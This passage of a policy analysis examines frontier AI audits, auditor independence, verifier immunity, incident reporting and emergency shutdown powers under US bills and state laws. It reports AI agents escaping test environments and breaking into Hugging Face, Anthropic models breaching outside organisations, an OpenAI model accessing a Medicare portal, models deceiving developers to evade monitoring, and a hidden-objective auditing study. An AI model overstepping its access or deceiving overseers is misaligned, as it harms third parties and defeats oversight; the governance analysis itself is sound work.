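The Illinois audit resembles the FRONTIER Act's compliance audit but covers more. The auditor checks compliance with everything the state law requires, including incident reporting and publication, whereas the federal auditor would check only the framework. The developer has 30 days to publish a redacted report and send it to the state's emergency management agency and Attorney General. Failing to have an audit can cost the developer up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that. Cooley (2026), another law firm, likened the requirement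 to the audits that the European Union's Digital Services Act imposes on large online platforms.

New York was nearly the first to require audits. Its legislature put an audit requirement in the RAISE Act, but negotiators removed it after months of heavy industry influence, according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). A bill in the New York State Senate would have a third party verify each large developer's compliance with its framework.

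California is regulating auditors before requiring any frontier developer to hire one. SB 813, one of two laws Governor Newsom signed on September 9, gives the Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2028 to develop criteria for designating IVOs, which can assess any kind of AI. The bill text in *SB 813* (2026), from the bill-tracking service GovBuddy, expressly states that no company has to use one. California's IVOs therefore have a much weaker role than the federal ones of the same name.

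An earlier version of SB 813 would have created a state commission to write minimum standards and more demanding "advanced safety standards", according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. Amendments on August 24 removed the commission and both sets of standards. The state designation that remains is voluntary, so a careless developer can ignore it. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit under one of the standards identified through SB 813 is relevant evidence but does not settle the case.

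From January 1, 2029, the companion law, AB 1405, requires anyone who sells or conducts a covered AI audit in California to join a public registry first, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The public can report misconduct through the registry. Licensed accountants in good standing are exempt from some of the requirements. The state agency expected an earlier version to cost $5 million to $10 million a year to run, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025).

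Legislators weakened AB 1405's independence rules before passing it. An earlier version barred auditors from taking a job with a company within 12 months of auditing it. The final law bars them from seeking or accepting such a job only while the audit is under way, so an auditor could join the developer within days of finishing. It also generally bans relationships likely to impair auditors' objectivity.

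### Choosing and paying the auditor

In Illinois and under the FRONTIER Act, the developer chooses and pays its own checker. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah, told a panel on December 1 that legislators there were working out how to prevent the resulting conflicts of interest (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

The FRONTIER Act forbids a large developer and its compliance auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and bans payment that depends on the audit's result. SB 813 has a similar rule on payment. These rules stop the crudest abuses, but the auditor's main incentive is still the hope of being hired again next year. An auditor earning $5 million a year from Cobalt has tens of millions at stake over a decade, even though no single fee depends on a favorable report.

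The best evidence on this comes from pollution audits. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India, where plants already had to choose and pay private firms to audit their emissions. For a random group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and sent other teams to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, these auditors also earned more for accurate readings.

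Under the old arrangement, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit on airborne particles, when 59% actually did. Auditors in the new arrangement were 80% less likely to pass a reading that was over the limit, and the plants they audited later polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from changing who paid the auditors.

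Bond ratings allow a cleaner test of whether it matters who pays. Until 1974 Standard & Poor's charged investors for rating corporate bonds, while Moody's already charged the companies that issued them. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. Moody's ratings were higher at first. After Standard & Poor's began charging issuers too, its ratings rose and the gap disappeared.

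Neither case closely resembles frontier AI. A frontier auditor would have a few very prominent clients, and missing a catastrophe would ruin its reputation. But the two studies make it doubtful that banning result-based fees is enough. A state agency could assign auditors and pay them from a pool funded by developers. A way to collect the money already exists in outline, because Illinois can charge large developers for the cost of administering its law and the FRONTIER Act includes a registration fee. Random assignment would work badly if only two or three firms were competent, but the agency could still choose the auditor.

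The Act lets the Under Secretary order an extra assessment to "reproduce or validate" an IVO's findings, which is similar to Gujarat's repeat measurements. If the Under Secretary ordered these assessments at random and gave them to a different IVO, every IVO would know that another might check its work. The Act has no rule against replacing an IVO after a harsh report, though the licensing regulations could add one.

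### What an auditor needs to see

An honest auditor can still miss a problem by looking at the wrong things. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue a concealed goal and asked four teams to investigate it without telling them what the goal was. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data found the goal. The fourth team failed to find it when it could only send the model prompts and read its answers.

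Four teams and one model are too few to show how much each kind of access helps. Still, the experiment suggests that the interface customers use may not be enough to verify a model's intentions. Model access matters less for a compliance audit, where the most important evidence may be emails, test logs and interviews.

The FRONTIER Act gives IVOs stronger rights than compliance auditors. The security rules a developer sets for an IVO must be reasonable and "narrowly tailored" to protect the developer's secrets. But the Act does not mention weights or training data. It gives IVOs access to systems and information "reasonably necessary" for the assessment, and a developer could argue that an IVO only needs to prompt the model and read its answers. The regulations on minimum requirements for assessments could settle this in advance, which would be better than leaving each IVO to negotiate with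 a company that can replace it.

### Standards and the supply of auditors

The trade associations' main objection to compulsory audits is that nobody knows how to do them yet. In *SB 315- Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (Veto Request)* (2026), CCIA told Governor Pritzker that "no credible or standardized ecosystem currently exists" for audits. CCIA argued that Illinois should first find out whether qualified auditors exist, what standards they would apply, how to keep them consistent and accountable, and whether they need a license. CCIA feared "process for process's sake". NetChoice's *Veto Request Letter to Gov. Pritzker on Illinois SB 315* called the requirement impossible to meet.

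As an alternative, CCIA recommended the approach of Virginia and Connecticut, which it said had decided to study the feasibility of independent verification before requiring it. The Connecticut law it cited was SB 5, which it had asked the state's governor to veto a month earlier. CCIA can support one part of a bill it opposes without contradicting itself, but the two positions suggest that it finds a study easier to support when the alternative is a stricter law.

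In December, CCIA's chief executive, Matt Schruers, told the same panel as Fiefia that legislators first had to decide what an audit would measure and against what standard. He suggested drawing on bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO).

BSA's *SB 813 (McNerney) California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission* (August 2026) opposed the bill even after amendments made it voluntary. BSA wanted California to build on the more than 20 AI standards that an international committee had already published. It also preferred that companies assess their own high-risk systems, through risk management programs and impact assessments, rather than undergo third-party audits.

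BSA's most persuasive criticism concerned the auditors' qualifications. SB 813 does not require an IVO to have minimum experience, a record of similar work, accreditation, or independently validated methods, yet customers and courts may take the state's designation as proof of quality. Stricter requirements would also favor established firms, and BSA's members include EY, one of the Big Four accounting firms. According to Wisor, people broadly expect the Big Four to carry out the Illinois audits.

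Wisor said developers could address the shortage of auditors by using either accounting firms or members of the AI Evaluator Forum. Each group has only some of the necessary skills. Accounting firms know how to test internal controls, document evidence and manage conflicts of interest, while the evaluators understand the models. They could work together, but the forum's members are small organizations that already have other work.

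CCIA's objection is weaker for compliance audits than for adequacy assessments. An auditor in Illinois does not need an agreed measure of catastrophic risk, because the law and the developer's own framework supply the standard. If Cobalt promised to run a test before release, the auditor can check whether it did. Vague promises will be harder to audit, but it would be useful for an auditor to report that a promise was too vague to check.

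The associations' argument about adequacy is much stronger. An IVO would get little feedback on its estimates of catastrophic risk. Suppose a careful IVO approves developers whose models carry a 0.2% annual risk of catastrophe, while a careless one accepts 3%. The careful IVO has a 98% chance of going ten years without a disaster (0.998^10), and the careless one has a 74% chance. After ten years without a disaster, the Under Secretary would have very little evidence of which IVO was careful, so the threat of losing a license after a failure is weaker than it looks.

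ISO standards would help with only part of this. ISO's main standard for managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001, sets requirements for how an organization runs its processes, but no limit on how much help a model may give with a pathogen. International standards also usually take about three years to write, by which time developers will have released several generations of models. Standards would be most useful for the parts of an audit that change slowly, such as how to handle evidence and disclose conflicts of interest.

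Waiting for complete standards would also delay the training of frontier auditors, because few firms will train them before anyone has to hire them. Illinois allowed almost 18 months for the market to develop. Less than four months after CCIA's letter, the six signatories of the White House Accord gave themselves about three months, so they presumably expected to find an auditor in that time, although this is easier for a company that also picks the standard. The FRONTIER Act would require the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programs for Congress, to report every year on how many IVOs exist, whether they can meet demand, and how independent they are.

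### Immunity for IVOs

Section 5(q) of the U.S. House of Representatives bill would protect a licensed IVO from almost every lawsuit over a catastrophe involving a model it assessed. Injured people, or the families of those killed, could sue only for willful misconduct, which they would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases. They could not demand documents until the IVO had a chance to ask the court to dismiss the case. People who lost only property could not sue the IVO, even for willful misconduct.

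The bill borrows its definition of willful misconduct from a law that protects makers of vaccines and other emergency medical products. To meet it, an IVO must have acted intentionally to achieve a wrongful purpose, knowingly without justification, and in disregard of a known or obvious risk very likely to outweigh any benefit. An IVO that skipped half its tests to save money would probably not meet that definition. An IVO that followed the Act and the Under Secretary's rules could not, as a matter of law, be found to have committed willful misconduct.

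There is good reason to give verifiers some protection from liability. The epidemic in the earlier Cobalt example caused $2 trillion in losses, more than any verifier could pay or insure against. Without a limit on liability, the firms with the most assets would stay out of the market, leaving only firms with too little to pay damages. The immunity covers only the IVO, so victims could still sue the developer under whatever other law applied.

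But the bill removes more liability than this argument requires. Congress could let victims sue for gross negligence and cap the damages at, say, ten times the IVO's annual fee. An IVO could insure against such claims, and the insurer would have its own reason to check that the tests were done properly. Under the bill as written, the main penalty for a careless IVO is the loss of its license. Section 5 forbids an IVO from knowingly misrepresenting its findings, but the section's fines apply only to developers.

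The compliance auditor gets no immunity, even though its job is narrower than an IVO's and it could probably contribute less to a catastrophe. An accounting firm might reasonably prefer to be an IVO. California's SB 813 gives its IVOs no immunity either, so a firm doing voluntary assessments there would be more exposed to lawsuits than one doing compulsory federal assessments of the most dangerous models.

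## Reporting safety incidents to the government

Even a good auditor may not learn of a safety failure until months after it happens, so frontier AI laws also require developers to report serious incidents themselves, within days or hours. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), the enacted text of SB 53, states in its findings that public authorities need timely reports to monitor, assess and respond to threats from frontier models.

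Reports can also help officials learn how to prevent future incidents. For that, they need candid accounts of many smaller events, including near misses, and a delay of a few weeks does little harm. In an emergency, they need to hear within hours, and only about serious events. Legislators have to decide what counts as an incident, when the reporting period begins, who receives the report and who may see it, and the choices that suit emergencies are often poor ones for learning.

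### What counts as an incident

The FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House of Representatives bill, lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone accesses, changes or copies a frontier model's weights without authorization;
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk (deception during a test meant to provoke it does not count).

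California's list looks almost identical, but tampering with weights and loss of control count only if they lead to death or bodily injury. New York's RAISE Act has the same limit, according to the encyclopedia article *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. In the table, an emergency means an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury.

| Law or bill | What counts | Deadline | Who receives the report |
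|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (not enacted) | The four kinds above, with no injury needed for weights or loss of control | 72 hours from a reasonable belief; 24 hours in an emergency | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security; law enforcement in an emergency |
| California SB 53 (in force) | The same four, but weights and loss of control only with death or injury | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours in an emergency | Office of Emergency Services; an appropriate authority in an emergency |
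| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | As in California | 72 hours from a determination or a reasonable belief; 24 hours in an emergency | Office in the Department of Financial Services; an appropriate authority in an emergency |
| Utah HB 286 (failed) | "Safety incidents" | 15 days | Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy |

The Utah entries come from Broadband Breakfast. The bill's sponsor, Doug Fiefia, plans to bring it back in the coming session, according to Keith.

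The injury requirement makes the state laws much weaker as a warning system. If a foreign intelligence service copied a model's weights, the theft itself would injure nobody, so California's law would not require the developer to report it until someone used the stolen model to hurt people. By then, officials would have lost their best chance to limit the damage.

New York's rule was originally broader. A draft in the New York State Senate covered events that gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", such as a frontier model acting autonomously in ways no user had requested. The version Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 kept this approach, according to the National Law Review, but this year's amendment replaced it with California's definition. Within months, several companies disclosed incidents that the older wording would probably have covered.

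Another House bill, the AI Incident Reporting Act, would give developers seven days to tell the Commerce Department about certain dangerous incidents. Representative Nathaniel Moran introduced it in June. PYMNTS's *House Republican Introduces Bill Requiring AI Firms to Report Serious Safety Incidents* (2026) says these incidents include models attempting to evade human oversight or undermine an operator's control, so the bill might cover even failed attempts. In the most serious cases, the department would have 48 hours to inform Congress.

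A broad definition can produce more reports than anyone can use. Suppose Cobalt, the invented giant, runs 50,000 tests of AI agents a month, and the agent strays outside its assigned task in one of every thousand. If each of those counted as loss of control, Cobalt would file 600 reports a year, and ten similar companies would file 6,000. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary would have to review every one. Twenty reviewers could get through them all at about six each a week, but they might easily miss the few that mattered.

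The number of reports therefore depends heavily on the meaning of "loss of control", which the Act does not define. The Under Secretary may also lack clear power to define it. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) describes the rulemaking authority as "narrow", and the subjects listed in section 3 do not include the definition of an incident.

Defining a reportable incident can take years if Congress leaves the job to an agency. In 2022 Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) and left the details to an agency. As of June 2026, officials still had no settled definition of a reportable incident, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). A definition for frontier AI should take less time, since it would cover perhaps a dozen developers, while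 CIRCIA applies to many thousands of organizations in very different industries. Congress could still save most of that time by writing the definition into the bill.

### When the clock starts

The June draft of the Great American AI Act gave developers 15 days to report an incident, and the FRONTIER Act cut this to 72 hours. When the reporting period starts can matter as much as how long it is. Suppose a Cobalt engineer finds records on the morning of Monday, March 1, strongly suggesting that someone has copied a model's weights, and investigators confirm it on Friday, March 12. Under the FRONTIER Act, Cobalt must report by the morning of March 4, because on March 1 it already had facts "sufficient to establish a reasonable belief". Under California's law, Cobalt could argue that it discovered the incident only on March 12, and report on March 27.

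New York's reporting period begins when the developer determines that a safety incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has, according to the text in IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, so a company cannot postpone its deadline simply by waiting for a final conclusion.

Reporting deadlines start only when someone at the company notices an incident, so a developer with poor monitoring can comply fully while learning about its incidents months late. Large developers must describe in their safety frameworks how they identify incidents, which gives an auditor something to check. Smaller frontier developers, such as the invented start-up Aster, don't have to do this.

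The federal 24-hour rule also has a gap, because it applies only if an incident threatens death or serious physical injury. If a model were about to cause $10 billion in damage to the banking system without endangering anyone, the developer would still have 72 hours to report it. The 24-hour report also goes to a law enforcement agency with jurisdiction, which might know nothing about AI, while the Under Secretary might not hear about the incident for another two days.

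### What the report contains and who sees it

A federal incident report could be very short. The FRONTIER Act requires the date, the reason the event counts as an incident, and whether it involved internal use of a model. Anything else would depend on later regulations. California's SB 53 and the reporting section of New York's RAISE Act (New York State Senate, *Reporting*, 2026) also require a "short and plain statement" of what happened. None of these lists includes the cause, the names of any victims or the developer's steps to contain the problem.

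A short first report makes sense when the deadline is 72 hours, because the people who would write a longer one are busy handling the incident. Developers can amend their reports later, but the FRONTIER Act sets no deadline for a fuller account. New York's office may require follow-up reports after an incident, according to PolicyRisk's *New York S 8828*. A federal rule requiring an account of causes within, say, 30 days would make the reports much more useful for preventing the next incident.

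The Under Secretary could also struggle to check what a developer says. The Canary Institute's July 2026 blog post *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that the incident-reporting provisions include no subpoena power. For the largest developers, the Under Secretary could order an extra assessment by an independent verification organization, but smaller developers have no such organization to assess them.

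In the meantime, Congress is relying on informal methods. Lau and colleagues reported that House members from both parties launched an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in November, which plans to use its members' contacts in industry and the intelligence services to find out what went wrong in an incident. These contacts can provide quick answers, but a developer can decline to talk.

The bill would let state attorneys general, who could also sue developers for violating the reporting rules, sign up to receive incident reports. Sharing reports with the states would stop a federal administration from quietly ignoring a serious one, but the risk of a lawsuit would give a company's lawyers a reason to remove anything candid before sending the report.

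The confidentiality rules are incomplete too. The Under Secretary must limit access to people with a specific need to know, but that restriction does not mention the attorneys general. The reporting section also has no express exemption from the Freedom of Information Act, and neither do the summaries of internal-use risks. California and New York both exempt incident reports from public-records requests. California officials may still share them with the legislature, the governor and the federal government, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025).

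Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary would send Congress and the president an anonymized annual summary of incidents, the first by January 1, 2028. That section of the bill does not require anyone to publish the summary. Anonymizing it would do little to hide who was involved because the industry is so small, especially if the victim has already told the press.

Americans for Responsible Innovation objected in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that whistleblowers had no way to report a violation of the law. An employee who knows a company has hidden an incident could report the incident through the bill's confidential channel for the public, but the bill has no provision for using that channel to report the concealment.

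### Quarterly summaries of internal risk

Large developers would also send the Under Secretary quarterly summaries of the risks from using their models internally, whether or not an incident has occurred. A developer might report that an unreleased model now writes most of the company's code and that the company's monitoring catches fewer of the model's mistakes than it did in spring. Officials could then ask for details before something goes wrong.

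The summaries might also reveal patterns that no single report would. If three companies described agents repeatedly leaving their test environments, the Under Secretary would have reason to suspect a common weakness, even if each company thought its own cases too minor to report. But the bill requires only a summary of the company's risk assessment, not a list of near misses, so a developer could leave out an escape it considered harmless.

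### Lessons from aviation and cybersecurity

American aviation uses separate systems for responding to accidents and learning from near misses. Aircraft operators must immediately notify the National Transportation Safety Board of an accident, and the board can issue subpoenas. Pilots, controllers and mechanics can report lesser problems confidentially to NASA, which has no power to punish them. Federal Aviation Administration rules prevent the agency from using these reports in enforcement cases, except for accidents and crimes. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within 10 days can usually avoid a penalty.

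NASA's system receives roughly 100,000 reports in a busy year, so an agency can manage a large volume if it has enough staff to sort the reports and nobody expects an emergency response to each one. However, *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that the FRONTIER Act provides no money for the Under Secretary's office.

Confidentiality does not guarantee that companies will take part. Railroads have a similar system, also run by NASA. *Federal Lawmakers Roll Out New Rail Safety Bill* describes a bill that would require Amtrak and the largest freight railroads to join that system for two years, which suggests that some of them had not joined voluntarily.

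CIRCIA gives companies more legal protection and the government more power than the FRONTIER Act does. Congress exempted CIRCIA reports from the Freedom of Information Act and generally barred agencies from using information obtained solely through a report to take enforcement action against the company. It also let the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency subpoena a company that appears to have failed to report.

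The Cyber Safety Review Board, which examined major cyber incidents, had no subpoena power and existed only under an executive order. The administration dissolved it in January 2025, in the middle of an investigation into a breach of telecommunications networks, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. Trump's Super Intelligence Force has told laboratories to report incidents, but no statute requires a later administration to continue these reporting arrangements either.

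The FRONTIER Act could borrow from both industries. Developers would still have to report serious incidents to the Under Secretary within 72 hours. CAISI, which cannot fine anyone, would collect reports of near misses and promise that enforcers could not use them. CAISI and the Under Secretary would both be part of the Commerce Department, so Congress would have to write that promise into law for developers to trust it.

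### BSA's conditions

BSA suggested in a July letter that any reporting duty should be narrow, give developers enough time, send reports to a single national recipient and not duplicate cybersecurity reports. BSA explained these requests only briefly, but there are good practical reasons for most of them.

BSA's example of a narrow trigger for reporting is the theft or unauthorized modification of model weights. Both are fairly definite events that an engineer can recognize without the legal advice that a term like "loss of control" might require. BSA also thinks incident reporting may be inappropriate outside frontier safety. Many of its members sell ordinary business software, and a broad precedent could eventually lead to reporting duties for their products.

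The request for more time reflects the confusion in the first few days after an incident. A company that reports early may blame the wrong model or overstate the damage, and a leak of the report could then harm the company unfairly. BSA did not say how long would be enough. When the first report needs only three facts and the company can correct it later, 72 hours seems reasonable.

If developers reported to a single recipient, they would not have to work out several definitions of an incident during a crisis. As of January 2027, a developer whose stolen weights lead to an injury will have to report it to New York within 72 hours and to California within 15 days. It may also have to report it under the EU's serious-incident rules. New York can partly remedy this, because its office may approve federal rules as an alternative standard for incident reporting, according to Davis Polk's *New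 York joins California*.

Incident reporting would also overlap with cybersecurity reporting. If a hacker stole weights from a listed company, the company might have to tell investors within four business days of deciding that the theft was material, and CIRCIA could require another report. But the trigger that BSA prefers is the most likely to cause this duplication, because stealing weights usually involves an ordinary computer intrusion. A model could escape its developer's control without a cyberattack, and existing rules might then not require the developer, which knows most about the model, to report it. Congress could prevent duplication by letting one form satisfy several agencies, without narrowing what developers have to report.

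### Three incidents from 2026

None of the best-known incidents of 2026 is known to have killed or injured anyone. The table applies each definition as if it had already been in force, though only California's was.

| Incident | FRONTIER Act | California and New York | BSA's example |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents breach Hugging Face, July 11–13 | Probably reportable, by July 23 | Only if it meets the deception test | Not reportable |
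| OpenAI model accesses a Medicare portal, June 18 | Possibly reportable, by September 3 at the latest | Only if it meets the deception test | Not reportable |
| Anthropic models breach three organizations, from April | Doubtful; 72 hours after Anthropic had reason to believe it | Only if it meets the deception test | Not reportable |

Utah's bill followed the California pattern in other respects. If it also followed California's definition of an incident, it would have missed the same cases.

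OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test of their cyber capabilities. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16. According to OpenAI's August technical report on the incident, the company found on July 20 that its own agents were probably responsible, and it told the public on July 21. The FRONTIER Act's 72-hour deadline, counted from OpenAI's discovery, would have fallen on July 23. The deadline would not have made the news public any sooner unless OpenAI had noticed earlier that the agents had left their test environment.

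*Congress moves at tech pace* interprets any escape from a test environment as loss of control and recommends that Congress write this into the definition. OpenAI could respond that it was still able to stop the agents and did so once it understood what was happening. An agency would probably accept the broader reading when agents have broken into another company, but a less serious escape would be harder to classify.

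It is also uncertain whether the incident would meet the deception criterion. That would depend on whether the agents had deceived OpenAI or merely gone unnoticed, and whether their conduct showed a "materially increased catastrophic risk". The exception for tests would probably not help OpenAI, because it covers only tests designed to provoke deception, and this one measured cyber skills.

Hugging Face could have reported the intrusion through the FRONTIER Act's public channel, but the Act lets the Under Secretary ignore reports from the public. It would be better to require the Under Secretary to review reports from apparent victims. An official who had both Hugging Face's account and a developer's report of missing agents could connect them before either company did.

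In the second case, an OpenAI model accessed a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program, on June 18. OpenAI learned of the access in August and told the Australian government on September 10. Even if it learned on August 31, a federal report would have been due by September 3. A September 10 report would meet California's deadline only if OpenAI discovered the access on or after August 26. Whether the access had to be reported at all would depend on whether the model had escaped OpenAI's control or was using access OpenAI had given it.

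The FRONTIER Act would have required the developer to report to the Under Secretary even if it had already told Australia. Section 4 does not require the developer to tell the victim, so it could have complied without warning Australia. The operator of a compromised health portal needs the warning more urgently than an official in Washington does. Congress could require developers to notify affected organizations as soon as they can identify them, with a short delay if law enforcement asks for one.

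The wording fits Anthropic's case least well. On July 30 the company disclosed that its models had breached three outside organizations during tests dating back to April, as Anadolu Agency reported. Anthropic had configured the tests incorrectly. It could argue that it never lost control of the models, because they were doing what the tests asked and its own mistake had put real systems within their reach. If Anthropic first had reason to believe on July 27 or later that a given breach had happened, a report on July 30 would have met the 72-hour deadline.

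The FRONTIER Act doesn't cover a model breaking into someone else's computer unless the damage is catastrophic, which for property means more than $1 billion. Whether the three cases count as incidents therefore depends on the undefined phrase "loss of control" or on the complicated deception test. Congress could add a fifth kind of incident, in which a frontier model gains unauthorized access to a system belonging to someone outside the company. This would be nearly as definite as BSA's example of stolen weights, and it would cover a break-in whether the model escaped or an employee made a mistake. Trahan's rewrite would expand incident reporting, according to a Politico report cited by Lau and colleagues, but her office had not released the full text as of late November.

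## Who enforces the rules and when a model can be stopped

An official who receives an alarming incident report needs the legal power to act on it and staff who understand it. The FRONTIER Act would put both in the Commerce Department. Rival proposals would rely on the Department of Homeland Security, a new department or a federal judge.

### Choosing a regulator

The Act divides responsibility between two officials. The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write the regulations, receive incident reports and license IVOs. The Secretary of Commerce would appoint the Under Secretary and decide whether to stop a model. The Secretary would have to consult the Under Secretary first but could ignore the advice. Unlike most under secretaries, this one would not need Senate confirmation. The U.S. House bill also gives the post no fixed term, so an Under Secretary who wrote unwelcome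 rules could quickly lose the job.

Commerce could build on CAISI and the bureau that runs export controls, both of which it already houses. But much of its work is promoting American business. The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar double role, promoting nuclear power while regulating its safety, until Congress abolished it in 1974 and gave the safety work to a separate commission. Commerce's independence is already in dispute. Lau and colleagues reported that in November, after criticism of the department's handling of a suspected AI chip smuggler, House Democrats began investigating whether Nvidia holdings associated with Secretary Howard Lutnick's family had influenced his decisions. A department spokesman said it had followed proper procedure.

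CAISI is the obvious alternative. The law firm McGuireWoods noted that the June draft of the Great American AI Act gave CAISI a central role in evaluation, standards, incident reporting and independent verification. OpenAI has also proposed a stronger CAISI, which would evaluate frontier models and measure recursive self-improvement. A commentary from the Institute for Security and Technology objected that the obligations in OpenAI's plan have to be met in sequence and depend on prerequisites the plan doesn't state. For example, CAISI could not fail a model on a severe-risk test until someone had developed a test that experts trusted.

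CAISI also depends on developers' goodwill. Developers let its staff test unreleased models because CAISI cannot punish them for what it finds. If it could fine them, their lawyers would want to control what the testers saw. That is a good reason to keep CAISI as a technical adviser and give enforcement to another body, which would then need a legal right to the evidence.

Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that Representative Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, wants a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence. A new department could hire staff for the task and would have no duty to promote the industry, but it would take time to build. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau opened a year after Congress created it in 2010, even though it inherited staff and powers from existing agencies.

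An industry body under public supervision could hire faster and pay better than a government agency. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organization, writes rules for American stockbrokers, inspects them and fines them, while the Securities and Exchange Commission approves its rules and hears appeals. FINRA oversees more than 3,000 firms, so no single firm can dominate it. An equivalent body for frontier AI might have ten members, and three or four of them would supply most of its money and expertise.

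The nuclear industry is a closer comparison because it has few operators and an accident at one damages them all. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects and confidentially grades its members' plants. Unlike the White House Accord, the institute works alongside a government regulator that can shut a plant down, so its members have a strong reason to listen.

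The Frontier Model Forum could grow into a similar institute. It could not do so under the FRONTIER Act as written, because the Act requires an IVO to show that it is independent of the AI industry. Congress would need to authorize the body separately and probably protect it from antitrust law, since competitors would be agreeing on when each could release a product.

Any regulator would compete for staff with companies that pay far more than the government. A regulator that can't hire enough experts may have to rely on the companies' own. The Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, and two of the planes later crashed, killing 346 people. The FRONTIER Act has conflict-of-interest rules for auditors and IVOs but adds none for the Under Secretary's office, where only general federal ethics law would apply. Barring the office's staff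 from joining a developer for two years after they leave would help, but it would also deter some of the best applicants.

### How Commerce stopped two models in June 2026

The federal government has already stopped frontier models without a law written for that purpose. On June 12, 2026, Commerce ordered Anthropic to restrict access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic then disabled both models for all customers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic*. Commerce had cited reports that users could override Fable 5's safeguards and use the model to create cybersecurity threats, and it gave the company 90 minutes, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026). Commerce lifted the restrictions on June 30, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

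Commerce relied on export control law, which governs transfers of sensitive technology. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called this application of the law unprecedented because the order targeted the mere use of a model. Congress has exempted most export control decisions from the ordinary procedure for court review, so the company had few ways to challenge the order.

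The legal site Just Security found it unclear why Commerce had singled out Anthropic. Some observers speculated that the decision was connected to the company's dispute with the Department of War, which had designated it a supply chain risk in February. Commerce may have had a sound technical reason, but customers and competitors had no good way to tell whether it was responding to a real emergency or a political dispute.

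Anthropic did not argue against the government having such a power, but it wanted a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear and grounded in technical facts", as quoted in Global Government Forum's *US forces Anthropic to shut down latest AI models*. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) also wanted legislation, which it argued had become urgent, and called the order a "de facto licensing regime".

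### Approval before release or a power to intervene

A true licensing regime would bar a developer from releasing a model until the government agreed, whereas an emergency power lets the developer proceed unless the government intervenes.

Several proposals lean toward requiring approval. Knapp (2026) writes in *Congress needs an AI framework now* that the AI Risk Evaluation Act, from Senators Hawley and Blumenthal, would make developers submit their most advanced models for testing and risk assessment before deployment. Landes reports that the Sanders and Casar bills would halt work on systems above 10^25 operations until a federal review process is running, with prison terms of up to 20 years for violations.

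The choice between prior approval and an emergency power matters most when the evidence is uncertain, as it was when verifiers disagreed about Cobalt's epidemic risk. Prior approval requires the developer to settle the doubt before selling the model, while an emergency power leaves the model on sale until the government has enough evidence to act.

Prior approval would need fewer reviewers than people may expect. If ten developers each released four models a year and a team of eight spent six weeks on each model, five teams, or 40 people, could do the work. If the developers also needed approval for 160 updates a year, and each took as long to review, the regulator would need about 200 people in total. The definition of a substantial update would therefore determine whether the regulator could keep up with its reviews or would have a permanent backlog.

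The case for requiring approval before release is much stronger for open-weight models, because an emergency order cannot recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. If a model stays on the developer's servers, an order to shut it down after release can still work if officials learn of the problem early enough. A licensing law would still need an emergency power, because approval before release would do nothing about danger during training or internal use.

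The FRONTIER Act requires something like a license. A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without filing an annual disclosure statement and paying a fee. But the statement covers only names, addresses, owners and contacts, and the Act does not let the Under Secretary reject a developer for being unsafe. The penalty for operating without a statement is $10,000 a day.

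Merger law offers a compromise. Companies planning a large merger must notify the government and usually wait 30 days, during which officials can ask questions or prepare to go to court. The FRONTIER Act lets a developer publish its transparency report on the day of release. If developers instead had to submit the report confidentially 30 days before release, the Secretary would have time to use the emergency power before a model could spread, and routine releases would not need approval.

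### An emergency order by day

Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act lets the Secretary suspend or restrict a model's development, deployment or internal use after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". The order can be partial, such as barring access by certain users or allowing the model to run only with a specified safeguard. By default, it also covers modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs, so a developer could not avoid the order through distillation.

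The Act defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". This is odd because a catastrophic risk is already only a possibility of harm. Read literally, the definition requires the risk to exist now, but the harm could be years away, so many frontier models might qualify. A court would probably give "imminent" its ordinary meaning, though Congress could avoid the argument by requiring that the harm itself be likely to occur soon. Unlike an IVO, the Secretary also does not have to weigh a model's benefits.

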